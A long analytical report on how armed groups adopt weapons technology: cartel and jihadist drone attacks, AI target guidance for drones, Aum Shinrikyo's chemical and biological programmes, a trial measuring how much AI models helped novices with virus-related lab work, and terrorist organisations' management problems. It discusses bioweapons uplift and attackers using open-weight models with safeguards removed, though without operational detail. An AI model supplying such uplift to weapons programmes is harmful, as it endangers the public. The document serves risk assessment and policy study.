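According to reports in July 2025, people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion, a force for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. As Kempkey and colleagues point out, the growth in attacks came earlier. The cartels went from 5 attacks a year to more than 200 without any known help from Ukraine.

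The cartels had money, and drones were easy to buy. Austin Doctor, a political scientist at NCITE, a terrorism research centre in Nebraska, said at a webinar that cartels face fewer limits on buying drone parts than on buying guns, and can get the parts from fairly normal shops (summarised in University of Nebraska at Omaha, 2026). The cartels also had experience developing their own equipment, such as armoured trucks for attacking rivals. War on the Rocks describes Latin America's criminal networks as important developers of drone tactics, not merely imitators.

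Ukrainian training could also teach cartels to fly FPV drones, which are harder to fly than quadcopters that hover by themselves. The first apparently confirmed cartel attack with an FPV drone came in April 2025 and failed. A group skilled with one kind of drone may still have to learn to use another from scratch.

The number of cartel attacks is hard to know. NCITE (2026) used publicly available information to study attacks, and its total for 2020 to 2025 was 221, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). The army's figures add up to 605 by mid-2023. Some of the gap arises because NCITE included only cartels that the American government has designated as terrorist organisations. Much of the rest is probably attacks that the press never reported. Databases built from public reports may miss a similar share elsewhere, particularly where few journalists can work.

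Colombia's armed groups had drones long before they attacked with them. The army seized nine in a raid on a FARC camp in 2002, but armed groups first attacked with drones in 2018. The first fatal attack killed a ten-year-old boy in July 2024. There were 323 attacks between January and September 2026, up 95 per cent from about 166 in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the Ideas for Peace Foundation, a Colombian think tank, reported in ABC News' *Colombia races to counter a surge in drone bomb attacks* (2026).

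In late November 2026, Colombian police in the city of Pasto seized three 3D printers that had been producing propellers, frames and other drone parts. They arrested five suspected members of the largest faction of former FARC fighters to reject the 2016 peace agreement. Camilo Mendoza, a retired air force major, said that groups had learned to make drones as legal imports became harder. He said printing is also cheaper, and a printer can sit in an ordinary house in a city. Local production has quickly made CSIS's June 2025 advice out of date. CSIS had recommended that governments concentrate on the supply of drones because criminal groups had no manufacturing base and depended on commercial models.

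The new restrictions seem to have changed how the groups got drones without reducing how many they used. The 3D printers used to make drone parts do not make motors, batteries or cameras, so someone still has to buy those parts. The supply chain that remains consists of small parts with many innocent uses. The groups have adjusted faster than the Colombian state, which has been slow to buy counter-drone equipment.

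Competition between criminals also drives their adoption of drones. A member of one Sinaloa Cartel faction has posed with a drone jammer that sells for about $100,000. If CSIS is right that the cartels now buy their own defences against drones, then drones have become dangerous enough to worry rich, well-armed rivals as well as the police.

### Attacks, deaths and territory

The number of attacks is a poor measure of how much harm they did. Military officials believed that the Islamic State's drone bombs killed more than a dozen people in all. Even 60 attacks a month would add up to 180 over three months, so most attacks probably killed nobody. The bombs wounded many more people. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from drones.

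A similar estimate for Colombia is roughly one death for every eight drone attacks in the first five months of 2025. ACLED recorded at least 11 deaths from drone attacks in that period, and about 92 attacks fell within it if the year's attacks were spread evenly up to September. The estimate is rough because different organisations counted the attacks and the deaths. In Mexico, KEDT (2026), a public broadcaster in Texas, reports that the army first acknowledged in August 2024 that cartel drones had killed soldiers. The army's own count of attacks had passed 600 long before then.

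| Where | Drone attacks | Known deaths | Territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Syria (Islamic State) | 60 to over 100 a month in spring 2017 | More than a dozen in total | Lost Mosul in July 2017 |
| Sahel (JNIM and FLA) | 235 from 2023 to mid-November 2026 | At least 4 Russians in one ambush | Took Kidal in April 2026 |
| Colombia | 323 from January to September 2026 | At least 11 from January to May 2025 | Attacks helped drive people from their homes |
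| Mexico | 605 from 2020 to mid-2023 | Army acknowledged first soldiers' deaths in August 2024 | Residents fled some villages |

Governments' drones seem to be much deadlier. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren't the Solution to Africa's Security Crises* reports that drone strikes in Africa rose from 31 in 2020, with 69 deaths, to 484 in 2024, with 1,176 deaths, which is more than two deaths per strike in both years. It connects the increase with a wave of purchases by African states. The drones that states buy can carry far heavier weapons, and Abdi Guled, an analyst whom Dass interviewed, considers payload one of the main limits on what African armed groups can do.

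But a few attacks can cause very large losses even when the average is low. Separatists in Ukraine once used drones to drop a grenade on an arms depot and blew up munitions worth an estimated $1 billion. Nearly all the destructive energy was already stored in the target. In May 2025 the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel killed 64 soldiers at Eknewan in Niger in an attack that included drones, although this total doesn't show how many the drones killed.

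Drones can also drive people from their homes. In 2023, about 600 people left Nuevo Caracol, a town in the Mexican state of Guerrero, amid constant drone attacks. CSIS thinks drones probably contributed to the displacement of more than 54,000 people from the Catatumbo region of Colombia. Groups that want to control roads, mines or drug routes may gain more from frightening people away than from killing them.

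Drones do less to help a group take and hold territory than the victory at Kidal suggests. The FLA and JNIM attacked the town at the same time, and the Russian troops there withdrew. Drones helped, but the two groups needed their fighters to occupy the town. The Islamic State flew far more drones over Mosul in 2017 than anyone had before, and it still lost the city. Its drones at most slowed an enemy that was much stronger on the ground. In both cases, drones made an existing force more effective, but the size of that force still largely decided who held the territory.

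Mali's war has continued since April. In September, JNIM ambushed a Russian convoy, hitting the vehicles with drones first, and killed at least four Russians. Russia's forces have increased their air strikes and brought in a new type of attack drone, according to The Straits Times' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026). Armies can also easily copy an advantage that costs a few hundred dollars.

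### What a state supplier adds

Groups that depend on civilian drones usually attack nearby targets. Chávez and Swed note that a non-state group needs a state sponsor to get medium-sized military drones, which are expensive and heavily regulated. Iran has supplied Hezbollah in Lebanon, Hamas in Gaza and the Houthis in Yemen.

In January 2019 a Houthi drone attacked a military parade and killed at least six people, among them the Yemeni government's head of military intelligence. That September, an attack on two Saudi oil facilities cut the world's daily oil supply by an estimated 5 per cent, and repairs took several days. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the American and Saudi governments blamed Iran. If Iran launched the attack, it shows the capability of a state rather than of a client like the Houthis. Either way, it did far more economic damage than anything JNIM or the cartels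 have done with shop-bought drones.

A patron gives a group's drones more range and carrying capacity, but it doesn't determine how ambitiously the group uses them. Hezbollah developed its drones slowly and, up to 2020, used them mostly for surveillance. In 2012 it flew an Iranian-made drone deep into southern Israel, possibly to photograph airfields and a nuclear reactor. The Islamic State, which had no patron, carried out many more drone attacks in a few months of 2017 than Hezbollah had in years.

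Drones and expertise can also spread further than the patron who supplied them intended. The Houthis have passed drone expertise on to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. In September 2024, security forces in northern Somalia arrested seven men who were smuggling armed drones. The security forces believed the drones came from the Houthis and were meant for al-Shabaab. The Houthis and al-Shabaab have very different ideologies, but were apparently willing to overlook their differences.

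### What AI guidance would change

A person still has to steer most attack drones to their targets, usually over a radio link. AI software on the drone can take over part of this job by recognising a vehicle or building in the camera's picture and steering towards it. The pilot then needs less skill, and the attack may succeed even if someone jams the signal. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones with some guidance of this kind.

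Ordinary automation has already removed much of the skill needed to fly a drone. Chávez and Swed describe an American, Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack the Pentagon and the Capitol with three explosive-laden drones. His aircraft needed a long runway, could carry little, and were hard to keep stable. Commercial drones can now take off and stabilise themselves, avoid obstacles, follow moving objects, and fly routes programmed in advance. Manufacturers added these features for photographers and surveyors, but the same features solved most of the technical problems Ferdaus faced.

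AI guidance would most help groups limited mainly by a shortage of trained pilots. Suppose a group's pilots hit their target with one drone in four, and guidance raises this to one in two. The group would then get twice as many hits from the same number of drones. It could also fly more drones at once if pilots had to pay attention only at the start of each flight. That would loosen Clauset and Gleditsch's labour limit only a little, because people would still have to obtain, assemble, transport and launch every drone.

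The effect on a group's ability to survive losses may matter more. The campaign against the Islamic State's drones included killing pilots and engineers, and a good pilot takes time to replace. Software can be copied in minutes, so a group that relied on it would lose less when a skilled pilot died or defected. The group would still need someone who could make the software work with whatever drones it had bought.

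The drone's guidance uses small programs that recognise objects in images. The large open-weight models described earlier are far too big to run on a drone, but they could help indirectly, for instance by assisting an inexperienced engineer with the programming.

It is unclear whether any non-state group had used AI guidance in an attack by late 2026. None of the accounts of the Islamic State, JNIM, the FLA, the Mexican cartels or Colombia's armed groups discussed above confirms a case. Kempkey and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that human skill had spread from conflict zones so far, but knowledge of AI had not. Reuters describes one drone in Mali that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle, but it also says that remote pilots fly FPV drones, so the phrase may be figurative.

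This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The FLA refused to tell Reuters what types of drone it used, and a video from a drone's camera can look much the same whether a person or a program steers the last few seconds. The FLA is also a plausible early user, because it has teachers from a war in which AI guidance is common. By October 2025, however, it was already flying a type of drone first used in Ukraine that is hard to jam, so it needs AI guidance less urgently than a group whose drones keep losing their signal.

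## Skill that instructions do not carry

The drone teams in Mali learned from people who had already used drones in a war. A group without such teachers has to work from instructions, which are often not enough even when they are correct.

Baking illustrates the difference between information, know-how and tacit knowledge. A bread recipe is information, which covers the quantities, the order of the steps and the oven temperature. Know-how is the ability to make good bread from the recipe, for instance by using less water when the flour is damp. Few recipes mention damp flour, but an experienced baker could explain what to do about it. Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that even the baker would struggle to put into words, such as recognising by touch when the dough is ready. Beginners acquire it by making a lot of bread, and they learn faster if someone tells them what went wrong with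 each loaf.

A recipe book supplies information and little else. An AI model can also answer a baker's question about damp flour, so it supplies some of the know-how that the book leaves out. It cannot feel the dough, although it may be able to judge it from a photograph. How much AI helps therefore depends on how much of the missing skill an expert could explain.

Laboratory instructions, like recipes, leave out details. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, writes that an experimental protocol usually reaches a new laboratory with a researcher who can demonstrate it. The new users then change the protocol and rarely record the changes, according to a passage quoted in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a discussion of her work. An outsider who follows the published version exactly may be using steps that experienced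 users abandoned long ago. If the experiment fails, the outsider may be unable to tell whether the materials, the equipment, the instructions or poor technique caused the failure.

### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the first half of the 1990s. Its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody, but its chemical weapons killed people in two cities. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed both programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) from interviews and correspondence with former cult leaders, some of them on death row. They corrected parts of the account in a second edition, *オウム真理教* (2012).

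Bleek reports in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Danzig and colleagues found that it had little trouble getting information or most of the materials its leaders wanted. But it lacked people with the right skills. It could not advertise for a weapons scientist, so it gave each job to whichever trusted member seemed closest to qualified.

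Seiichi Endo, who ran the cult's biological programme, had left graduate studies at Kyoto University to join the cult. His work at the university was on viruses, but the cult's programme used bacteria. In 1990, after the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament and lost badly, Endo's team tried to produce a bacterial poison. The team made perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid, which cult members sprayed from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities did not notice the attack.

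There had been signs that the liquid was not toxic. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning. Tests on mice also showed no toxic effect, though some of the mice died, which left room for doubt. The cult dismantled its facilities later that year because it feared a police raid. It returned to biological weapons in 1992, this time with anthrax, and failed again. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

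Nobody knows exactly why the biological programme failed. Endo blamed the spraying equipment, while others in the cult blamed the bacteria. Secrecy made it hard to get a second opinion, and Endo kept his position despite the failures because of his high rank, which he owed largely to his religious standing and fundraising. Years later, the surviving leaders still could not say whether he had ever had a dangerous product. Practice improves a skill only if people can tell a good result from a bad one, and Endo's team often could not.

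The chemical programme depended on Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry. He learned mainly from the scientific literature, made some improvements of his own and produced the nerve agent sarin in the laboratory. The cult then built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked. In March 1995, expecting a police raid, members hurriedly prepared a weak batch and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Officially, more than 6,000 others were injured, although Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm.

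Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)). Chemists can also check a product's quality in about an hour, whereas biologists may need long tests, during which living organisms can change. As a rule of thumb, Danzig and colleagues estimate that a conventional bomb takes days to make, a chemical weapon weeks and a biological weapon months.

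Tsuchiya was an unusually good chemist and Endo was working outside his speciality, so the results of the chemical and biological programmes might have been closer if the cult had recruited a mediocre chemist and a good bacteriologist. Danzig and colleagues accept that this difference in skill mattered but think the more general causes mattered too. They also reconstructed the biological programme without interviewing Endo, who led it, and his former colleagues had good reason to blame him.

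Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, thinks the cult most likely never had a harmful strain of bacteria. This was partly a supply problem, because the cult was afraid to order one from a legitimate collection. But Bleek also thinks it would probably have failed at a later stage even with a harmful strain. In the chain described earlier, several of Aum's links were close to zero, so fixing one would hardly have changed the result.

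Other groups may be less inept than Aum, whose failure Bleek attributes as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and a participant in the weapons work, believed the cult would have mass-produced sarin within a few more years. He may have been wrong, but the cult kept returning to its weapons after failures and accidents, and in chemistry this persistence eventually worked. Tacit knowledge comes from trial and error, so a group with time, money and no police attention can acquire some of it without a teacher.

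### Programmes with money and experts

The Soviet Union and the United States had far more money and trained scientists than Aum, but their bioweapons programmes also achieved less than intended. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued from these programmes in *Barriers to bioweapons* that a state may still fail after gathering the necessary information and expertise. She developed the argument in a 2014 book of the same name, using interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan.

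| Biological weapons programme | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | $10 million |

According to the book, the United States spent $700 million and got a small arsenal of bombs, but no missiles to carry the biological agents. The Soviet Union put known pathogens into a variety of weapons, but its work on engineered pathogens, the program's main aim in its last two decades, stayed at an exploratory stage.

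Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that much of the knowledge in a large project is spread across a team, with each member knowing only a part. This knowledge fades if people stop using it and transfers poorly from one microbe to another. Hiring good scientists therefore achieves little unless they can work together for years, talk openly and admit mistakes. In the Soviet programme, rigid planning, shortages, political interference and secrecy led staff to concentrate on following the "correct" procedures, and some faked results. According to Eden and colleagues, the American programme suffered from repeated reorganisations, poor coordination and generally low priority.

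This argument is stronger for arsenals than for single attacks. Eden and colleagues also note that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria. The Soviet programme may have disappointed its planners, but a terrorist group could do terrible harm with far less than it achieved. Such a group would also have far fewer experts, so we can't tell from the state programmes whether a small group could carry out one attack.

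Kathleen Vogel made a related case to American intelligence analysts in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence. Volume 57, Number 3* (2013). She objected that the claim that biology was "deskilling" overlooks troubleshooting and the conditions in which people use the equipment. Deskilling meant that automation and ready-made kits would soon let people with little training do what had once needed experts. But a machine that works well in a university may not work in an outpost in Afghanistan. Vogel also cited long-term studies in which new biotechnologies typically took 35 years to become useful. That figure is a poor guide to weapons, which do not have to be safe, effective and profitable as medicines do.

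Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied her argument to AI in a podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024). She says that new tools, including AI, do not overcome the barrier, because users need new expertise to solve the problems the tools create. This is convincing for laboratory machines but less obviously true of a chatbot, which can explain its own use and help with the problems that other tools create. But a chatbot also makes mistakes, which a beginner may not recognise. Experiments are needed to determine whether the help outweighs the mistakes.

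### Novices with and without AI

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial of this in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

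Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants first learned to measure small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus, and the final task was measuring genetic material. Staff gave safety training but no instructions for the tasks. Participants had to work out what to do and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

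| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Experts' and forecasters' prediction for the core tasks | 27% | 12% |

The trial detected no effect of AI on its main outcome, which was whether participants completed all three core tasks. But so few people completed them that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

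Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few participants had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

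The trial showed no sign that small gains multiply across a sequence of tasks. A 1.4-fold gain at each of three independent tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing all three, but the same statistical model estimates only a 1.3-fold gain for the core sequence, with a range that again includes no gain.

More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor and have to judge by eye whether the cells are healthy. Apparently many beginners can learn it from videos and practice. This weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge to stop a determined group, even one without AI.

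But the participants had advantages that Aum's members lacked. They had a working laboratory and suitable supplies, did not have to hide, and could send DNA samples away for testing and get results within 24 hours. Endo's team never had feedback that reliable. The trial also made some of the tasks easier than they would be in reality and tested each task separately, so nobody had to combine them into a complete project.

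### Why the models helped so little

People with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60 per cent of them uploaded pictures. Yet the groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

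YouTube's popularity suggests that demonstration matters, as one would expect if much of the skill is tacit. But the models also often recommended the wrong sequences and supplies in the DNA task. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but the requests were correct about as often. Better models could correct these errors of information without any progress on tacit knowledge.

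AI helps novices much more with tasks done entirely on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. On one test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without it. Novices with AI often came close to or exceeded the results of human experts. AI more than tripled novices' scores on these written and coding tasks, but the best estimate of its benefit in the laboratory is a gain of about 40 per cent per task, which suggests that laboratory work requires something these tests do not measure.

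The laboratory results also come from older models. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. By the summer of 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which the American government's testing centre rated about level with GPT-5.2 in overall capability. A lagging actor can therefore now use a model that is probably better than almost any the participants used. Hong and colleagues gave participants models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so the trial was similar in this respect to an attacker using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

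Several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This is a reasonable precaution, but it isn't evidence that the models would have given such help. Active Site's trial could not rule out meaningful help either.

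### Can AI replace a mentor?

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, which creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. If a person can learn such work from documents, a model that answers questions and analyzes photographs of failed attempts should make it even easier to learn.

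The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can do difficult chemistry without a teacher. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Danzig's explanation of Aum is already consistent with a chemist learning a great deal from written sources. It is also a single success, and researchers rarely write case studies of people who tried something similar and gave up. If many others failed, we should expect such successes less often.

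*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, published in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues that analysts overestimate the importance of explicit knowledge, the kind people can write down, and underestimate the work of joining the stages of a project together. On this view, help with one laboratory task is a poor measure of the danger, because a weapons programme also needs people, equipment and routines that keep working from one stage to the next. Aum's experience supports this, since the cult made sarin in the laboratory but failed to mass-produce it in its factory. But it killed people with the laboratory sarin, so a group can do serious harm without mastering every stage.

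AI can do some of a mentor's jobs better than others. It can already answer questions at any hour, and its answers should keep getting more accurate. Videos provide much of the demonstration. Diagnosing a failure is harder for AI, because a photograph shows only some of what a mentor at the bench would notice, and the beginner has to know what to photograph. With either AI or a mentor, someone still has to test the product to find out whether it works.

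A downloaded model would have given Aum the second opinion it lacked, without telling an outsider about the program. It would probably have drawn the obvious conclusion from the man who fell into the tank. But better advice does little for a group whose leaders don't want to hear it. Endo would have had to describe his results honestly, and Asahara to trust a computer over one of his favourites.

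The most direct test would be to repeat Active Site's trial with current models and add a third group taught by human mentors. If the AI group did about as well as the mentored group, and much better than the group with only the internet, AI could replace most of what a mentor provides. If mentors helped a lot and AI only a little, people would still have to teach the missing skill in person. If neither helped much, the limit would be lack of practice, which only more time in a laboratory would overcome.

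If 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, such a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate with 90 per cent confidence. A smaller trial could be more informative if it gave people longer to finish or recorded why each attempt failed. Failures caused by wrong advice would point to a problem that better models can solve, while failures despite correct advice would point to tacit knowledge. A trial in which participants also had to set up their own laboratory would test the claim that joining the stages together is the hardest part.

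Until someone runs these trials, the evidence favours an intermediate position. AI will probably supply most of the know-how that experts can explain, because the models' worst failures in 2025 were factual. A group will still need time to practise and get feedback on real equipment. But more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, so lacking tacit knowledge may delay a patient group with a laboratory more than it prevents them from succeeding.

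### Beginners and experts

Experts can often use AI better than beginners because they know what to ask, notice wrong answers and already have the manual skills to act on the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason AI helped their novices less than it helped trained researchers in other studies. Their data cannot confirm this. Prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but nearly all the participants had very little experience.

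Novices have more room to improve, so their gains can look larger even when they matter less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice group's chance of success from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent, and a skilled group's from 30 per cent to 36 per cent. The novices' chance has risen by 40 per cent and the skilled group's by only 20 per cent. But AI has added only 0.4 percentage points to the novices' chance and 6 to the skilled group's, so 15 novice groups would have to try for AI to add as many successes, on average, as it adds when one skilled group tries. Which kind of group matters more depends on how many of each make an attempt.

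The people who gain most from a model may be those with general scientific training but the wrong speciality, such as Endo. He knew how to work in a laboratory and would have recognised many bad answers, but he lacked experience with the organisms he had to use. A model that could answer questions about those organisms could have helped him more than it would help a complete beginner, who lacks the basic skills, or a bacteriologist, who would already know most of the answers. Active Site's trial excluded people like him because it admitted only those with almost no laboratory experience.

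## Recruiting, trusting and coordinating people in secret

A group that has found skilled people still has to get them to work together without the police noticing. Ordinary organisations rely on contracts, accounts and meetings, all of which are dangerous for a secret one.

### The terrorist's dilemma

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro, in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), argues that terrorist leaders have much the same management problems as company directors and fewer ways to solve them. A leader cannot raise all the money, buy all the materials and carry out every attack himself, so he has to delegate. This causes problems because some members don't share his goals. Some want money, and others want more violence than is good for the cause. He also sees little of what they do, because everyone works in hiding.

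A leader can't learn much about a member from one failed attack, which may have failed because the member pocketed half the budget or because of bad luck. Ahmed Ressam, who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport, drew the attention of American border agents in December 1999 because he was nervous, fumbling and sweating. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, suggest that he might have got through if he had not caught malaria in Afghanistan. To tell dishonesty from bad luck, a leader has to know how each member has done over many jobs, so somebody has to keep track.

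A terrorist leader also needs a way to punish people, but he can't take them to court, and a member he throws out may go to the police. Punishment can also split the group. David Ervine once made bombs for the Ulster Volunteer Force, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. He said its leaders let some "heinous and counterproductive" acts go unpunished in the late 1980s because they had to keep their members' support. Shapiro (2013), in *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists*, reports this conversation and warns that Ervine's account is self-interested.

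Leaders therefore ask for reports, receipts and lists of names, any of which can lead the authorities to the group. A leader who asks for less is safer from the police but has less control over money and violence. According to Marone's (2014) review of the book, four things determine how hard this trade-off is: how far the members' aims differ from the leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks would help the cause, and how much pressure the government puts on the group.

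Terrorist groups' paperwork can cover even minor expenses. In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander gave an explosives expert 75,000 rupees for his family's flights to Egypt, and later rebuked him for spending 40,000 and keeping the rest. Members of Italy's Red Brigades recalled spending more time accounting for their activities than training or preparing attacks.

Shapiro and Siegel looked for such problems in 90 memoirs by members of terrorist groups. They found significant conflicts of interest between leaders and members in 57, and at least three levels of authority in 65. Twenty-five mentioned records that could have helped the authorities. In 1986 French police seized a large collection of documents from ETA, the Basque separatist group, and French and Spanish police used them in a series of damaging raids. A year later French police caught one of ETA's leaders carrying a chart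 of its structure.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq's successor organisation kept increasingly detailed records, even though American-led forces were hunting it. A late 2006 report from one of its units near the Syrian border covered almost two months and grouped spending into broad categories. By February 2007, a report covered 15 days and listed each payment with its recipient and purpose. Coalition forces captured these papers in a raid near Sinjar that October. Captured papers can't show how common record-keeping is, because groups that keep no records leave nothing to capture. The memoirs are a better guide, though their writers had little reason to describe bookkeeping.

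### Why a group keeps members it doesn't trust

A terrorist leader can't replace people who perform badly as easily as a company with plenty of applicants can, because few people are willing to become terrorists and any new recruit may be an informer. Shapiro and Siegel modelled a leader who has only two middlemen, one more reliable than the other. The leader gives one of them money for an attack, and that middleman decides how much to steal.

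If the leader always used the more reliable man, that man could steal without consequences. The leader can discourage theft by switching to the less reliable man after a failure, even though this makes the next attack less likely to succeed. The threat works only if both sides know what happened before, and because leaders are often killed or captured, the group needs records that outlast them. The model helps explain why terrorist groups keep employing people they know to be unreliable.

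Each additional member adds labour but also another chance of exposure. As a rough illustration, suppose each member has an independent 2 per cent chance per year of exposing the whole group, through informing, arrest or carelessness, and that exposure destroys all of that year's work.

| Members | Chance of exposure in a year | Expected work, in member-years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4.5 |
| 12 | 22% | 9.4 |
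| 20 | 33% | 13.4 |
| 50 | 64% | 18.2 |
| 80 | 80% | 15.9 |

This group gains from growing until it has about 50 members. After that, each new member adds more risk than labour.

Real groups can improve on these odds by dividing into cells, so that one arrest exposes only a few people. The Provisional IRA did this between 1976 and 1979, and also set up an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. Marone points out that it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control, which seems to contradict the dilemma. Shapiro answers that the IRA had introduced "new organizational technology", and that this is rare. Marone reasonably asks what counts as such a technology and whether it is rare. AI may turn out to be another example of one.

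Exposure also matters less where the government is too weak to act on it. Once a group has driven the police out of a city, it can keep a list of its members' salaries there with much less risk. The Islamic State, which grew out of the organisation that had kept the Sinjar records, ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria soon after Shapiro wrote in 2013 that vigilant security agencies would keep terrorist groups down to a tolerable nuisance.

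### Links between groups

Suicide bombing is a good test of how much organisation matters, because the equipment is cheap and the harder task is finding, preparing and replacing people willing to die. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), found that groups often learned how to do this from one another. Before al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998, it already had money, weapons and committed members. It still sent people to learn from Hezbollah, which had bombed the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, even though the two groups disagreed about theology. Hamas probably learned from Hezbollah as well, after Israel deported 415 Palestinians, most of them Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992.

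Horowitz then compared 233 groups that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person. Groups with strong links to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt suicide bombing, and older groups were less likely. Among religious groups, the estimated probability of adoption was 50 to 60 per cent for those up to five years old, 27 per cent at 15 years and 15 per cent at 22. Among non-religious groups it never exceeded 7.5 per cent, and age made no significant difference. Horowitz attributes the decline with age to older groups having more people whose standing depends on the old methods, and more who can block a change.

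Horowitz's measure of age is a problem because it counts the years from a group's founding to 2006, regardless of when the group adopted suicide bombing or whether it had already broken up. A "15-year-old" group is therefore one founded in 1991, and the youngest groups appeared after 2000, when suicide bombing was already well known and al-Qaeda was spreading it. Some of the apparent effect of age may instead be an effect of when the group was founded. Gilli and Gilli, who dispute Horowitz's wider theory, argue in a reply published by H-Diplo/ISSF that a group's size measures its flexibility better than its age does.

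The evidence on links between groups is more convincing. *Twenty-first Century Diffusion Patterns*, a thesis held at Tufts University, traced the spread of suicide bombing from 1981 to 2000 and also found that it passed between groups that shared social networks. Chávez and Swed found that ties to other groups were the best predictor of drone programmes.

Even if age makes groups rigid, an old group might still reorganise around AI by letting its younger members experiment. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* notes that younger members familiar with modern communications drove many of the Islamic State's technology efforts.

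Gartenstein-Ross, Jones and Shear argue in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* that armed groups' adoption of technology depends on their ability to learn as organisations. A group has learned something only if others can use the knowledge after the member who worked it out has died or left. The Islamic State's standard forms for drone flights probably helped with this. But an enemy could also capture those forms, so a group that keeps records in order to learn faces the same dilemma as one that keeps them to control its spending.

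### Hezbollah in 2006

Organisation also affects how a group fights once it has modern weapons. Stephen Biddle's *Nonstate Warfare* (2021) draws on 137 interviews with people who took part in campaigns in Croatia, Israel, Iraq, Lebanon and Somalia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In one of its cases, the 2006 war with Israel, Hezbollah defended ground for 34 days much as a regular army would, from fortified villages and with guided anti-tank missiles, and Israel's casualties were unexpectedly heavy.

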